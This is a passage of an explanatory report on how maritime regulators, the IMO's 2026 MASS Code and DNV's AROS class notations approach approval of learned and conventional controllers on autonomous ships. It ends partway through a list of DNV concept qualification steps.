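# What maritime regulators require before trusting learned controllers on autonomous vessels

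## How ships are approved and what a learned controller changes

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Software on board may keep the ship on its route, bring it alongside a quay or steer it clear of other traffic. Engineers can write the rule the software uses to choose rudder and engine commands, or have a computer fit the rule to data or simulated practice. Software with a fitted rule, usually a neural network, is called a learned controller. A merchant ship needs official approval with either kind of controller, and the approval procedures were developed for steel hulls, engines and licensed officers.

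### Who decides

Governments agree on the international rules for shipping at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The two sets of rules that matter most here are SOLAS, the convention on the safety of life at sea, and COLREG, the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions. The Administration, the government of the State whose flag a ship flies, applies them to that ship.

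Many Administrations lack the engineers or the worldwide presence to inspect their own fleets. The conventions listed in the IMO's *Recognized Organizations* allow them to delegate surveys to outside bodies, though Administrations should keep enough knowledgeable staff to oversee the work. These bodies are usually classification societies, private technical organisations such as DNV, ABS and Bureau Veritas that write their own rules for ships and check ships against them. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) estimates in *Classification what why how* (2022) that its members class over 90 percent of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

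A society's engineers review the plans of a new ship. Its surveyors attend the building and the sea trials, and they return for periodical surveys once the ship is in service. The resulting certificate is narrower than it sounds. According to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022), it attests only that the ship complies with the society's own rules, and nobody should read it as a warranty of safety. A surveyor may go aboard only once in twelve months, and then looks at a sample of the structure and machinery. IACS also lists what usually falls outside classification, and the list includes the number and qualification of the crew and the ship's manoeuvring performance. A learned controller does part of the crew's work and decides how the ship manoeuvres, so it sits largely in territory that the societies have by tradition left to others. (They can extend their checks to such matters through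 special class notations.)

Coastal States also have limited authority over foreign ships. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a State may claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, through which foreign ships have a right of innocent passage. The coastal State may regulate traffic there, but it may not impose its own rules on the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. It is doubtful whether such international rules exist for a ship with nobody on the bridge, since the IMO's code for autonomous ships, in effect since 1 July 2026, is not mandatory. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, reports that the draft resolution accompanying the code urges coastal States to admit autonomous ships if they are convinced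 that the ships comply with the code.

### Approval by equivalence

Much ship regulation prescribes the equipment or arrangement a ship must have. A designer who departs from a rule can still get approval by showing that the new design is as safe as one that follows it. The general procedure is in the IMO's *Guidelines for the approval of alternatives and equivalents* (MSC.1/Circ.1455, 2013). It is not specific to software, and the Danish Maritime Authority's *DMA RO Circular no 30*, for instance, requires it for alternative energy sources on ships. DNV describes the IMO procedure as the current route for flag States to admit autonomous ships, and bases its own guideline for such ships on it.

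The applicant first drafts a preliminary design and lists the rules that the design departs from. A workshop of designers, operators and safety specialists then identifies what could go wrong. If they find nothing that rules out the concept, the Administration may approve the preliminary design with conditions, but this does not guarantee final approval. The applicant then completes the final design, analyses its risks in more detail and carries out the tests agreed with the Administration. Final approval usually brings further conditions, such as extra surveys or monitoring in service, which the Administration may relax as experience builds up. A classification society can do much of this work for the Administration, but the Administration decides whether to approve the design. The approval should apply only to ships that were flying that Administration's flag when the Administration granted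 it.

How much analysis the applicant owes depends on novelty, which the circular grades in four categories.

| Category | Technology and use | Risk analysis | After entry into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proven technology in a known use | None | Existing rules and the ship's safety management system |
| 2 | Limited field history in a known use, or proven technology in a new use | Hazard identification, with more analysis if it turns up medium or high hazards | Internal surveys |
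| 3 | Unproven technology in a known use, or limited field history in a new use | At least partly quantified | Internal or external surveys, with extra ones if necessary |
| 4 | Unproven technology in a new use | Quantified for every contribution to risk | Continuous monitoring, with reports to the Administration, until enough experience exists |

A neural network that avoids collisions while an officer keeps watch seems to belong in category 3, and the same network on an uncrewed ship in category 4. The circular also counts proven technology in a new environment as new technology, so a docking controller's good record in one harbour does not fully count in another.

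Two provisions of the circular strongly affect learned controllers. The first is that an applicant should not normally replace a safety measure in the design with an operational or procedural one. Having a person stand by to take over when the software errs is arguably an operational measure. If so, an applicant cannot base the whole safety argument on that person.

The comparison itself is also difficult. Under IMO guidance, the safety level of the replaced requirement should be made explicit so that the replacement can be compared with it. That is feasible for a fire door but much harder for an officer of the watch. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites estimates that human error causes 89 to 96 percent of collisions. This is a share of collisions, not a collision rate, so it does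 not prove that software will do better, though people sometimes treat it as proof. A fair comparison needs a rate whose denominator includes the encounters that officers resolved without incident.

Where no IMO rule or industry standard exists, the applicant and the Administration may instead agree on an acceptable level of risk. This keeps the route open, at the price of case-by-case negotiation. The classification societies were unhappy with that position before the IMO adopted its code. In its position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, IACS counted 191 of its own resolutions that assume a person on board, and named the lack of specific requirements for autonomous hardware and software as the main barrier. Without such requirements, it argued, nobody can clearly define what verification and validation should consist of. (Verification shows that a system meets its stated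 requirements; validation shows that it is safe and effective in real use.)

### The collision regulations

The rules for collision avoidance are set out in COLREG, which applies to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. Its text, as printed in the US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* (2024), distinguishes three kinds of encounter between power-driven ships in sight of one another.

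In a head-on encounter, two ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, and both turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port to port. In an overtaking encounter, one ship approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side), and the overtaking ship keeps clear. In a crossing encounter, the ship with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if possible, avoids passing ahead of the other.

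The ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel. The other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to act, and must do so once the two are so close that the give-way vessel alone cannot prevent a collision.

Suppose ship A heads north at 12 knots. Ship B, four nautical miles north and four east of A, heads west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point, X, in 20 minutes.

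```
  X <-------/---------------- B   heads west, stands on
  :        /
  :      /
  :     /
  :   /
  :  /
  | /      A turns to starboard here
  |
  A        heads north, gives way
```

From A's bridge, B stays on the same compass bearing while the distance shrinks, so under Rule 7 there is a risk of collision. A has B to starboard, so A gives way. If A turns 30 degrees to starboard after five minutes, it passes behind B at a closest distance of about 1.1 nautical miles (ignoring the time a ship takes to turn). If A turns only 10 degrees, it still passes behind B, but at a closest distance of about 0.37 nautical miles.

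COLREG sets no numerical limit for accepting one of these manoeuvres and rejecting the other. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action", and Rule 8 requires that the ships pass at a "safe distance" and that the other ship can readily see the turn, by eye or on radar. The drafters used numbers elsewhere, such as requiring a ship of 50 metres or more to carry a masthead light visible at six miles, but they left manoeuvres to seamanship. Rule 2 also provides for departing from the rules to avoid immediate danger. An officer can apply these rules by judgement, but anyone who programs or trains a controller has to put a number on "safe distance", explicitly or implicitly, and an approver then has to decide whether that number is acceptable.

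### How a controller learns

Engineers most often train these controllers with reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. At each time step, ship A's controller receives the *state*, a list of numbers such as A's speed, heading and rate of turn, and the distance and bearing to ship B. It returns an *action*, such as a rudder angle and an engine speed. The simulator then calculates where both ships are a moment later and issues a *reward*, which might include a small positive number for progress along the route, a small penalty for passing within half a mile of B, and a large penalty for a collision. The engineers write the reward formula, which encodes their reading of COLREG.

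The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions whose parameters start out random. Training consists of running thousands or millions of simulated encounters and adjusting the parameters after each batch, so that the policy earns more of the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. After training, the engineers normally freeze the parameters, and the ship's computer only evaluates the network. If the policy turns 30 degrees to starboard when a ship crosses from the right, it does so because such turns scored well in the simulator, not because anyone wrote that rule.

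Model predictive control (MPC) is a useful contrast, since it is a well-established conventional method for the same tasks. An MPC controller contains an explicit model of the vessel, a function f that gives the next state x from the present state and the command u. At each step it searches for the sequence of commands over the next few minutes that

- minimises a cost, such as deviation from the route plus fuel use,
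- subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), rudder angle within its mechanical limits, and distance to every other ship at least d.

It carries out the first command of the best sequence, takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

An examiner can look up d, the closest an MPC controller may bring A to B. In the RL controller, the half-mile limit appears only in the reward, as a penalty that the policy may have learned to incur occasionally in exchange for a shorter route. MPC gives the examiner a list of assumptions to check one by one, but the controller can still be unsafe. Its vessel model can be wrong in shallow water or strong wind, and at times no sequence of commands may satisfy all the constraints.

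### Seeing and steering

Autonomous ships can use machine learning for two jobs, perception and control. Learned perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, for example by recognising a small boat in a camera image. Learned control uses this description to choose a manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar line between a ship's navigational layer, which fuses sensor data into a picture of the situation, and the guidance and control layer, which uses that picture. Under the COLREGs, perception serves the look-out duty in Rule 5, while control has to satisfy the rules on manoeuvring.

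An approver can test perception software on a large set of images in which people have marked the boats, and count how many it misses by day, at night and in rain. It is harder to decide how many misses are tolerable and whether the images resemble the waters where the ship will sail. Control can't be tested this way because a manoeuvre has no single right answer. Several turns may be acceptable, each one changes what happens next, and the other ship may respond to it, so testing control means running whole encounters from start to finish. Perception also affects control, so a controller that did well in simulation with exact positions for every ship may do worse with a camera's estimates of them. Evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does, and a ship can have learned perception with entirely conventional control.

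### What the approver loses

Plan review works because an engineer can read a drawing and see what it implies. A small policy network with ten inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs has 4,994 parameters. An engineer can inspect them all, but none corresponds to a give-way rule. This makes an equivalence case harder to make, because the applicant must have assessed all potential hazards and failure modes by the time of approval. Zhang and colleagues note that the opacity of neural networks also makes it hard for remote operators and nearby seafarers to predict what the ship will do.

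Testing can make up for some of this, but only for conditions like those in the tests. A network returns a command for any input, including a current stronger than any in the simulator or an encounter with three ships when training had only two. The output may not show that the network is extrapolating. MPC can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, but an engineer can look for the assumption in the model that failed.

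A learned controller also changes how maintenance affects approval. Classification is designed for ships that change slowly, through wear and corrosion, and are surveyed periodically. If an MPC controller passes too close to buoys, an engineer can raise one distance limit and review that one line, although its effects still need testing. Retraining a network to fix the same fault can change all 4,994 parameters, including those that produced correct head-on manoeuvres in last year's approval tests. Those tests were evidence about the old network, and rerunning them costs little in simulation but a good deal more in sea trials.

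## The IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) as resolution MSC.595(111). The code supplements SOLAS and COLREG, which stay binding. It is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" where a convention would use "shall", but an applicant who wants one of its certificates must still satisfy them.

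Part I contains the purpose and definitions. Part II sets out principles for every autonomous ship, on matters such as approval, risk assessment, software and crewing. Part III has chapters on particular functions, such as navigation and fire protection, and an Administration may waive chapters that do not fit a given ship. According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), parts I and II are prescriptive and part III is goal-based, meaning that it sets the required result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. The division is not strict, since some of the vaguest provisions are in part II.

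### What the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS chapter I, except high-speed craft and government ships on non-commercial service. It does not cover passenger ferries, even autonomous ones. The resolution also invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

The code applies to a ship only if the technology augments or replaces functions that a crew on board would otherwise perform (preamble, paragraph 3) and the Administration judges that compliance with other rules is "impracticable or insufficient" (2.1). It then applies function by function, even when people on board handle everything else (2.3). For example, a container ship with a full crew and a computer that avoids collisions by itself would need to meet the code's navigation provisions for the computer and the ordinary rules for the rest.

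The definition of "autonomous" in 4.2 covers equipment that, under specified conditions, determines control actions without human intervention. Under 4.7, control actions include acquiring and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. A camera system that picks out small boats therefore seems to be autonomous equipment, like the software that turns the rudder.

None of the 44 definitions in Chapter 4 covers artificial intelligence or machine learning. Technology neutrality is one of the code's founding principles (1.2.5), although the IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), describes the ships as "AI-enabled". Two provisions seem to have been written with machine learning in mind. Paragraph 10.4 mentions auditable data sources, and 10.8 is a single sentence on preventing "unintended bias" that doesn't explain what bias would be on a ship.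 One plausible example is a detector that misses wooden fishing boats because its training images showed mostly steel merchant ships.

The code's neutrality is practical because a definition of machine learning written in 2026 could be out of date before the code becomes mandatory. The disadvantage is that the same paragraphs apply to an RL policy and an MPC controller. None of them requires an applicant to justify the reward formula or to show that the test encounters were kept separate from the training encounters.

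### Inside and outside the operational envelope

Chapter 8 has the most influence on where an operator may use a learned controller. Its basic document is the concept of operations (ConOps), which describes what the ship will do, where, and with what human involvement. The ConOps contains an *operational envelope*, which describes the capabilities and limitations of the ship as a whole: its area, its weather and traffic limits, and the division of tasks between people and software. It also contains many *operational design domains* (ODDs), each of which is the range of conditions in which one system works as intended. These include internal conditions, such as a failed component, as well as external ones, such as wave height.

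Suppose an uncrewed coastal cargo ship has an operational envelope that permits sailing in fog if its radar works and it keeps to six knots or less. Its collision-avoidance software uses the radar and a camera system whose operational design domain (ODD) covers only visibility of two miles or more.

1. Visibility falls to one mile. The camera system is outside its ODD, but the ship slows to six knots and continues on radar, still inside its envelope. Under 8.3.3 this is a *degraded state*, and the voyage may go on.
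2. The radar fails. Nothing in the envelope permits fog without radar, so the ship has left its envelope and should enter a predefined *fallback state* (8.4.1). In this case it stops, holds its position with thrusters, sounds fog signals and alerts the remote operator.
3. The thrusters lose power and the ship drifts towards shoals. It is now beyond its fallback state, and under 8.5 a *contingency plan* takes effect: the ship drops its anchor and the remote operator calls a tug.

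If the software had kept steering at six knots after the radar failed, the ship would have been in an *unsafe state*, which the code defines in 4.41 as operating outside the envelope without being in a fallback state.

Designers have to define each fallback state in advance, in testable terms, including how the ship enters and leaves it (8.4.2). A fallback state should not carry an intolerable risk, and if the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time (8.4.4). A stopped ship drifts and can obstruct a busy channel, so a fallback state that suits open water may not suit a strait. An uncrewed ship that loses communications after a security incident should also enter a fallback state (12.6), so at least one has to work without a remote operator.

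Engineers can write the fallback routine by hand even if the main controller is a neural network. A conventional routine that stops the ship and holds its position can go through ordinary plan review. The remaining difficulty is knowing when to switch to it.

Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, an autonomous system should be able to "detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". Paragraph 13.4.1 adds alerts for a critical system that is about to exceed its ODD, so the system also has to look ahead. For wind speed or visibility, the check compares a measurement with a limit. This kind of check can be insufficient for a neural network. Suppose the ODD permits up to eight ships within six miles, and three of them converge on the ship from different sides in a pattern that never came up in training. Every measured quantity is within its limit, so the check passes, yet the applicant has no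 evidence about what the policy will do. Paragraph 8.3.2.2 covers only the written ODD, which can differ from the range of situations for which evidence exists. An Administration could require the ODD to describe patterns of encounter as well as weather and ship counts, though the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of ships.

The code's terms are not entirely consistent. Paragraph 9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance after a failure, which looks more like a degraded state under 8.3.3. The difference matters because a ship in a degraded state may continue its voyage. It would help an applicant to agree on the terms with the Administration in the ConOps.

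### Five steps to approval

The approval process in chapter 6 follows the IMO's 2013 procedure for equivalents. The party seeking approval, the *submitter*, works through five steps with the Administration. The steps may overlap, and the documents go through several versions. Annex 1 lists what the submitter delivers.

| Step | Main documents |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | ConOps, outline design, high-level risk assessment, first version of the approval basis, list of actions |
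| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, updated ConOps with the operational envelope, task allocation summary, regulatory gap analysis, verification and validation (V and V) plan |
| 3. Testing, simulation and other verification | Test procedures beforehand, test reports afterwards |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents, summary of the equivalence justifications, proposed surveys and operating requirements |
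| 5. Operation | Revised documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change |

The approval basis contains the requirements the ship must meet, and tests must have shown that it meets them by final approval. The Administration approves a first version of the approval basis at the end of step 1 and should expect it to change substantially.

Step 2 contains most of the argument. The risk assessment has to cover systematic and systemic failures as well as broken components. Systematic failures result from inadequate work processes (4.36), and a reward formula that undervalues distance to other ships would arguably be one. Systemic failures come from flaws in the structure of the whole system, such as unforeseen interactions between its parts (4.37). For example, a camera system and a steering policy might each pass their own tests but fail when used together. Measures against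 these hazards should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is higher (7.9), and the submitter has to verify that the measures work (7.10).

The task allocation summary states which tasks are done by people and which by software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should be detailed enough for the Administration to evaluate the human operators' workload. The regulatory gap analysis lists the rules the ship departs from and links each departure to the risk analysis meant to justify it.

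The V and V plan is probably the most demanding document for a learned controller. The topics it should cover include boundary conditions, reactions to faults, fallback states and "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing". The last item is relevant to neural networks because a network will still return a rudder command if a camera image freezes, a radar track jumps half a mile or a position arrives two seconds late. Annex 1 does not specify how many such inputs to test or what counts as a pass. The submitter proposes the tests and the Administration approves them.

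Because this approval comes before the main tests, the submitter cannot later select the encounters that the policy handled well. This protection is incomplete, because annex 1 (3.1) also allows updates to the plan and the approval basis in light of the test results. An Administration would need to distinguish a correction to a badly designed test from a change that lowers the standard.

A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate. An attached record lists the ship's limitations, the entry conditions and responses for each fallback state, and the authorised departures from other rules.

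### Trials, simulation and software updates

Full-scale tests have to take place at sea, so section 5.5 provides for provisional certificates. The Administration may issue one, for a stated period and area, after the submitter has tested the individual systems and the Administration has accepted any simulation results. A recognised organisation, such as a classification society, may issue the full certificate, but 5.5.3 assigns the provisional one to the Administration. During the May session there was uncertainty about whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue it, and the adopted text assigns the task to the flag State.

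A ship under trial should have extra layers of protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final one (6.4.3). That could mean keeping officers on the bridge of a ship that will later sail without them. This precaution is sensible, but the trial then provides little evidence about how the ship performs without them.

Annex 1 recommends model tests or simulation before the full-scale test, but states in 3.5 that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". This matters more for learned controllers than for most equipment, because developers train them almost entirely in simulators. A week at sea might bring only a few dozen encounters with other vessels, and staging a near-collision between two loaded merchant ships would be too dangerous. Full-scale tests are better suited to checking the simulator, for example whether the real ship turns as quickly as the simulated one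 and whether the real sensors perform as well. The code does not specify how many tests of either kind are enough, or what statistical claim they should support.

Paragraph 5.2.2.4 requires an additional survey after any major modification of an autonomous system. The examples include updates "that may affect the compatibility, security and stability of any software system". Retraining a network does not obviously fall under this wording, since the new network may be as compatible, secure and stable as the old one and still manoeuvre differently. A cautious surveyor would treat retraining as a major modification, which the open-ended list of examples permits.

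Other paragraphs of the code only partly address retraining. The operator should re-evaluate the concept of operations (ConOps) after a software change (8.2.5), and testing should continue throughout the software's life (10.2). But 6.4.2 calls for repeating the affected part of the risk assessment when a change alters the ConOps, and retraining can change a network's parameters without altering the ConOps. An Administration could close this gap by requiring, in the approval basis, a fixed set of tests after any retraining.

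Ships should also log enough data to reconstruct their operations completely, including automated decisions, and keep the data for at least 30 days (9.10). If a network is frozen, an investigator can rerun the right version on the logged inputs and get the same command, although the rerun does not explain the command. Annual surveys should include operational records as appropriate (5.2.2.3), but an operator who kept data for only 30 days could show the surveyor just the last month of the year's records.

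### Explainability without a test

Paragraph 10.4 requires software to be "transparent and explainable" throughout its operational life and "for all decision-making processes". Read literally, this includes every rudder command. Under the paragraph's second sentence, relevant personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

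The IMO did not define "explainable", and 10.4 contains no test or threshold. It also does not specify who the relevant personnel are. A surveyor with a month to study the design, a remote operator with two minutes to act and an accident investigator need different explanations.

A lenient reading requires only that the submitter document the simulator, the reward, the data and the tests in a form an auditor can check. Any well-run RL project could do this, and nobody would need to know why the policy turned 30 degrees when 20 might have been enough. A strict reading requires the submitter to give a reason for each manoeuvre. A neural network's output does not include reasons, so the submitter would have to add a method that generates them, such as a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, and show that the reasons match what the network computes. A plausible but wrong explanation would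 be worse than none, because an operator might rely on it.

The second sentence of 10.4 seems to favour the lenient reading, because it is about understanding the technology in general. Other provisions support a stricter one. Under 8.7.1, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs and, as appropriate, verify its decisions. Under 10.7, the information they receive should be accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous. The code provides no measure for any of these terms either.

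A footnote to chapter 10 refers to eight standards and guidelines on subjects such as functional safety, integrated navigation systems and software quality. None has machine learning in its title. Chapter 10 is in part II, which applies to every ship under the code, so each Administration that follows the code has to decide how the chapter applies to learned controllers, and their decisions may differ.

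### The master and the override

Every autonomous ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever its mode of operation (8.7.3). The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is (14.2.1). Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with one responsible at any time. The code sets no maximum number of ships per remote operator, but adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review (6.4.2).

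The people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task" (8.7.2). They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation first (8.7.4). How much time they have depends on when they learn that something is wrong. In the earlier crossing encounter, ships A and B would meet after 20 minutes. If A's policy does nothing and the operator notices after 17 minutes, the operator has three minutes to understand the situation and turn a heavy ship. The code provides for alerts when a system leaves its ODD, but a bad decision inside the ODD may not trigger one. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can take over at such short notice.

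Under 16.5, an operator should be able to override the navigation system from any place where navigation can be controlled. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Independence appears to rule out a "stop" signal that is just another input the network has learned to obey, so the override should bypass the network.

A remote override also needs a working data link. Connectivity should survive any single failure (17.2.5), but a second failure could leave an uncrewed ship with only its fallback state. Developers therefore have good reason to develop the fallback routine as carefully as the controller, and not to count the remote operator as the only layer of protection under 7.9.

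### What the code requires of collision avoidance

An autonomous ship has to comply with COLREG like any other ship (16.2), and it has no privilege over conventional ships (8.1.1). Section 16.4.3 requires that the navigation system have a means of acting in accordance with COLREG to prevent collisions and groundings. It then lists three expected performances:

- Decisions to alter course or speed should be timely and respect safe operating limits.
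- Any avoiding action should be based on an assessment of the risk and of the action necessary to avoid it.
- The action should not lead to another situation that presents an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

This list includes no minimum distance or time, so 16.4.3 is no more help than COLREG in deciding whether ship A may pass only 0.37 nautical miles behind B. The term "intolerable risk" does not help much, since 4.18 defines it as a level of risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

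The second expected performance is harder to demonstrate for RL than for MPC. An examiner can identify the risk assessment as a step in an MPC controller's calculation, but any equivalent inside a policy network would be hard to locate. The submitter could calculate the closest approach separately and use the result to veto dangerous commands. An Administration might accept the resulting action as "based on" an assessment, or it might object that the assessment only limits a choice made on other grounds.

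The third concerns encounters with several ships, where ship A's turn to avoid ship B may put it in the path of ship C. Here, at least, the test is clear in principle. The submitter can run such encounters and examine what follows each manoeuvre, provided someone has first set a numerical threshold for intolerable risk.

### As safe as a conventional ship

All these provisions share one benchmark, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. It appears in the preamble, the objectives (1.3.1), the criteria for approval (6.2) and the chapter on risk assessment (7.1), but never as a number.

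"Expected" can mean either what the rules require of a crewed ship or what crewed ships achieve. COLREG requires a proper look-out at all times, but officers sometimes fall asleep. A detector that occasionally misses a small boat falls short of the rule, yet it might still keep a better look-out than the average bridge crew at four in the morning.

If the benchmark is actual performance, someone has to choose which conventional ships to compare against, because they range from new gas carriers with experienced crews to old coasters with tired ones. The conditions have to match as well. An autonomous ship restricted to good visibility and light traffic may have few accidents for that reason alone. Serious collisions are also rare, so a handful of autonomous ships could sail for many years before anyone could tell whether they are as safe as conventional ones.

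The comparison is even harder because it involves different kinds of harm. An uncrewed ship has nobody on board who could be injured, but also nobody who could fight a fire. Paragraph 7.1 lists persons on board, the environment and the safety of the ship itself, but does not specify whether an improvement in one can compensate for a loss in another.

In practice, 6.2 lets the parties proceed without measuring the benchmark. The submitter develops evaluation criteria from parts II and III and the risk assessment, and agrees them with the Administration. A ship that meets the criteria counts as safe enough. This makes approval feasible, but the outcome then depends on how demanding and competent the Administration is. However, the certificate lapses if the ship changes flag, and the new Administration should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies (5.6.1). This gives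 some protection against owners who obtain approval from a lenient flag State and then move to another.

### The negotiations and the road to a mandatory code

Delegations generally supported the code in May 2026, but the IMO report records some reservations. One State raised the possibility of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with higher levels of autonomy, and reiterated its right to regulate their entry into its waters. The final resolution leaves coastal States some discretion over entry, since its appeal to admit autonomous ships covers only those that comply with the code "together with any additional measures necessary" for safety within their jurisdictions.

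Another concern was that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. The code leaves many thresholds to the Administration, so this is a serious problem, and it probably means more delegation to classification societies. The Cook Islands asked how the IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who lose their jobs.

Delegations also disagreed about the human role. One argued that there was too little experience to decide whether a remote operations centre can count as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge, and wanted to wait for operational evidence. The working group kept the provision, and 14.1.3 leaves the decision to each Administration. The committee postponed Saudi Arabia's proposal to add human-automation interaction to the code until the *experience-building phase*, when governments and companies will report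 how the voluntary code works in practice.

The committee agreed to hold such a phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise it. That discussion moved to the committee's 112th session, in December 2026, along with work on a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. No outcome appears to have been published by 5 December. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and the Republic of Korea a three-stage scheme modelled on the one for the ballast water convention. Other delegations wanted to keep the reporting burden low. *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code*, a commentary by the industry association Shipping Australia, compares the phase to a stress test because the code's real-world performance is untested.

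Accident reports alone would not provide the rates needed to compare autonomous ships fairly with crewed ones. The reporting template would also need to cover hours sailed, encounters, departures from the operational envelope and human takeovers, and someone would still have to collect comparable figures for crewed ships. For learned controllers, each report would also need to identify the network version so that results from before and after retraining are not mixed.

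The revised road map, annexed to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), covers both this data collection and the drafting of a mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter XVI to give it force. According to the IMO announcement, drafting is due to start in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. The date may still change, because the road map includes an assessment of whether the mandatory code is mature enough.

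## How DNV approves autonomous ships

Classification societies will probably propose many of the thresholds that the IMO's code leaves open. DNV, based in Norway, has offered a route to approval since 2018, eight years before the IMO adopted its code. It consists of a guideline, DNV-CG-0264, on how to assess a new design, and a family of class notations called Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS). A class notation is a label on a ship's class certificate that shows the ship meets an extra set of rules. DNV calls these ships *autoremote*. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* that the word covers any function with more decision support, remote control or autonomy than a conventional crewed ship has.

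### From guideline to class notation

According to The Maritime Executive's *DNV GL Releases Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ship Guidelines*, shipowners with a new concept could use the guideline's first edition, from September 2018, to work towards approval by the flag State, and equipment suppliers could use it to seek an *approval in principle*. An approval in principle is a classification society's statement that a design appears feasible under its rules, and it does not permit anyone to operate a ship.

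The second edition of DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021) sets out the approval processes in section 3 and gives technical guidance on remote navigation, remote engineering, control centres and communications in sections 4 to 7. It covers four types of concept, all of which leave a person in charge of the watch. In one, software supports an officer on the bridge and may take over tasks such as look-out. In the other three, people ashore stand the navigational or engineering watch.

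DNV updated the guideline again, using lessons from its projects, and made it the baseline for AROS. The current version also covers different modes of operation, as well as safety functions and operations functions, which had no sections of their own in 2021.

The AROS notations are in Part 6, Chapter 12 of DNV's ship rules (DNV-RU-SHIP) and have been available since 1 January 2025. The July 2025 edition of the rules is now in force, and the July 2026 edition will replace it on 1 January 2027. Neither DNV's *Now available* (2025) nor its *Now available* (2026) lists AROS among the main changes, so the notations have probably changed little since their launch.

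Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work at DNV, write that the older, case-by-case approach led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and a lot of extra engineering work. AROS keeps that approach's risk process and adds fixed *functional requirements*, which describe what the ship must be able to do. These vary with the notation, but according to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the ship must generally be able to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship.

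### Reading an AROS notation

A notation first names a function: navigation, engineering, safety or operations (tasks specific to the ship's mission). It then gives one or more categories, which describe how software and people share the work.

| Category | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Connects the operator to the ship | Run the function from somewhere other than the ship |
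| Decision support | Analyses information and gives advice | Decide whether to act on the advice |
| Supervised autonomy | Decides and acts without waiting for acknowledgement | See the system's intentions in real time and can stop or override it |
| Full autonomy | Decides and acts | Intervene only in exceptional circumstances |

The last part is the location of control, which can be on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two (HC). In DNV's example, a ship has the notations AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). Its navigation software gives advice on some parts of the voyage and steers under supervision on others, while people control the machinery remotely. Both the crew and operators elsewhere can run the ship.

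Moving from decision support to supervised autonomy can take little engineering but have large consequences. Suppose the software on ship A, in the earlier crossing encounter, calculates that A should turn 30 degrees to starboard. Under decision support, A holds its course until an officer accepts the advice, whereas under supervised autonomy, A turns unless someone stops it. The same neural network could do both jobs, but a distracted officer would fail to act on its good advice in the first case and fail to stop its mistakes in the second.

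The notation doesn't show how the software works. A learned policy and a hand-written model predictive controller with the same division of work would receive the same notation, so a port authority that reads AROS-NAV(SA,HC) on a certificate cannot tell whether a neural network is steering.

### Concept qualification

Concept qualification, in section 3.2 of the guideline, is for a ship that departs from existing rules and needs its Administration's explicit approval. DNV's *Autoremote vessels* lists the documents that DNV assesses. The process builds on the IMO's 2013 procedure for equivalents, so the work runs roughly in this order:

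1. The applicant, often the shipowner, writes the ConOps. Most societies expect it to describe the ship's mission, the phases of the voyage, and the operating modes and envelopes, according to EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency.
2. The applicant adds a safety philosophy, a design philosophy and a maintenance philosophy. These are statements of general approach. A safety philosophy might state, for instance, that no single failure may leave the ship unable to stop.
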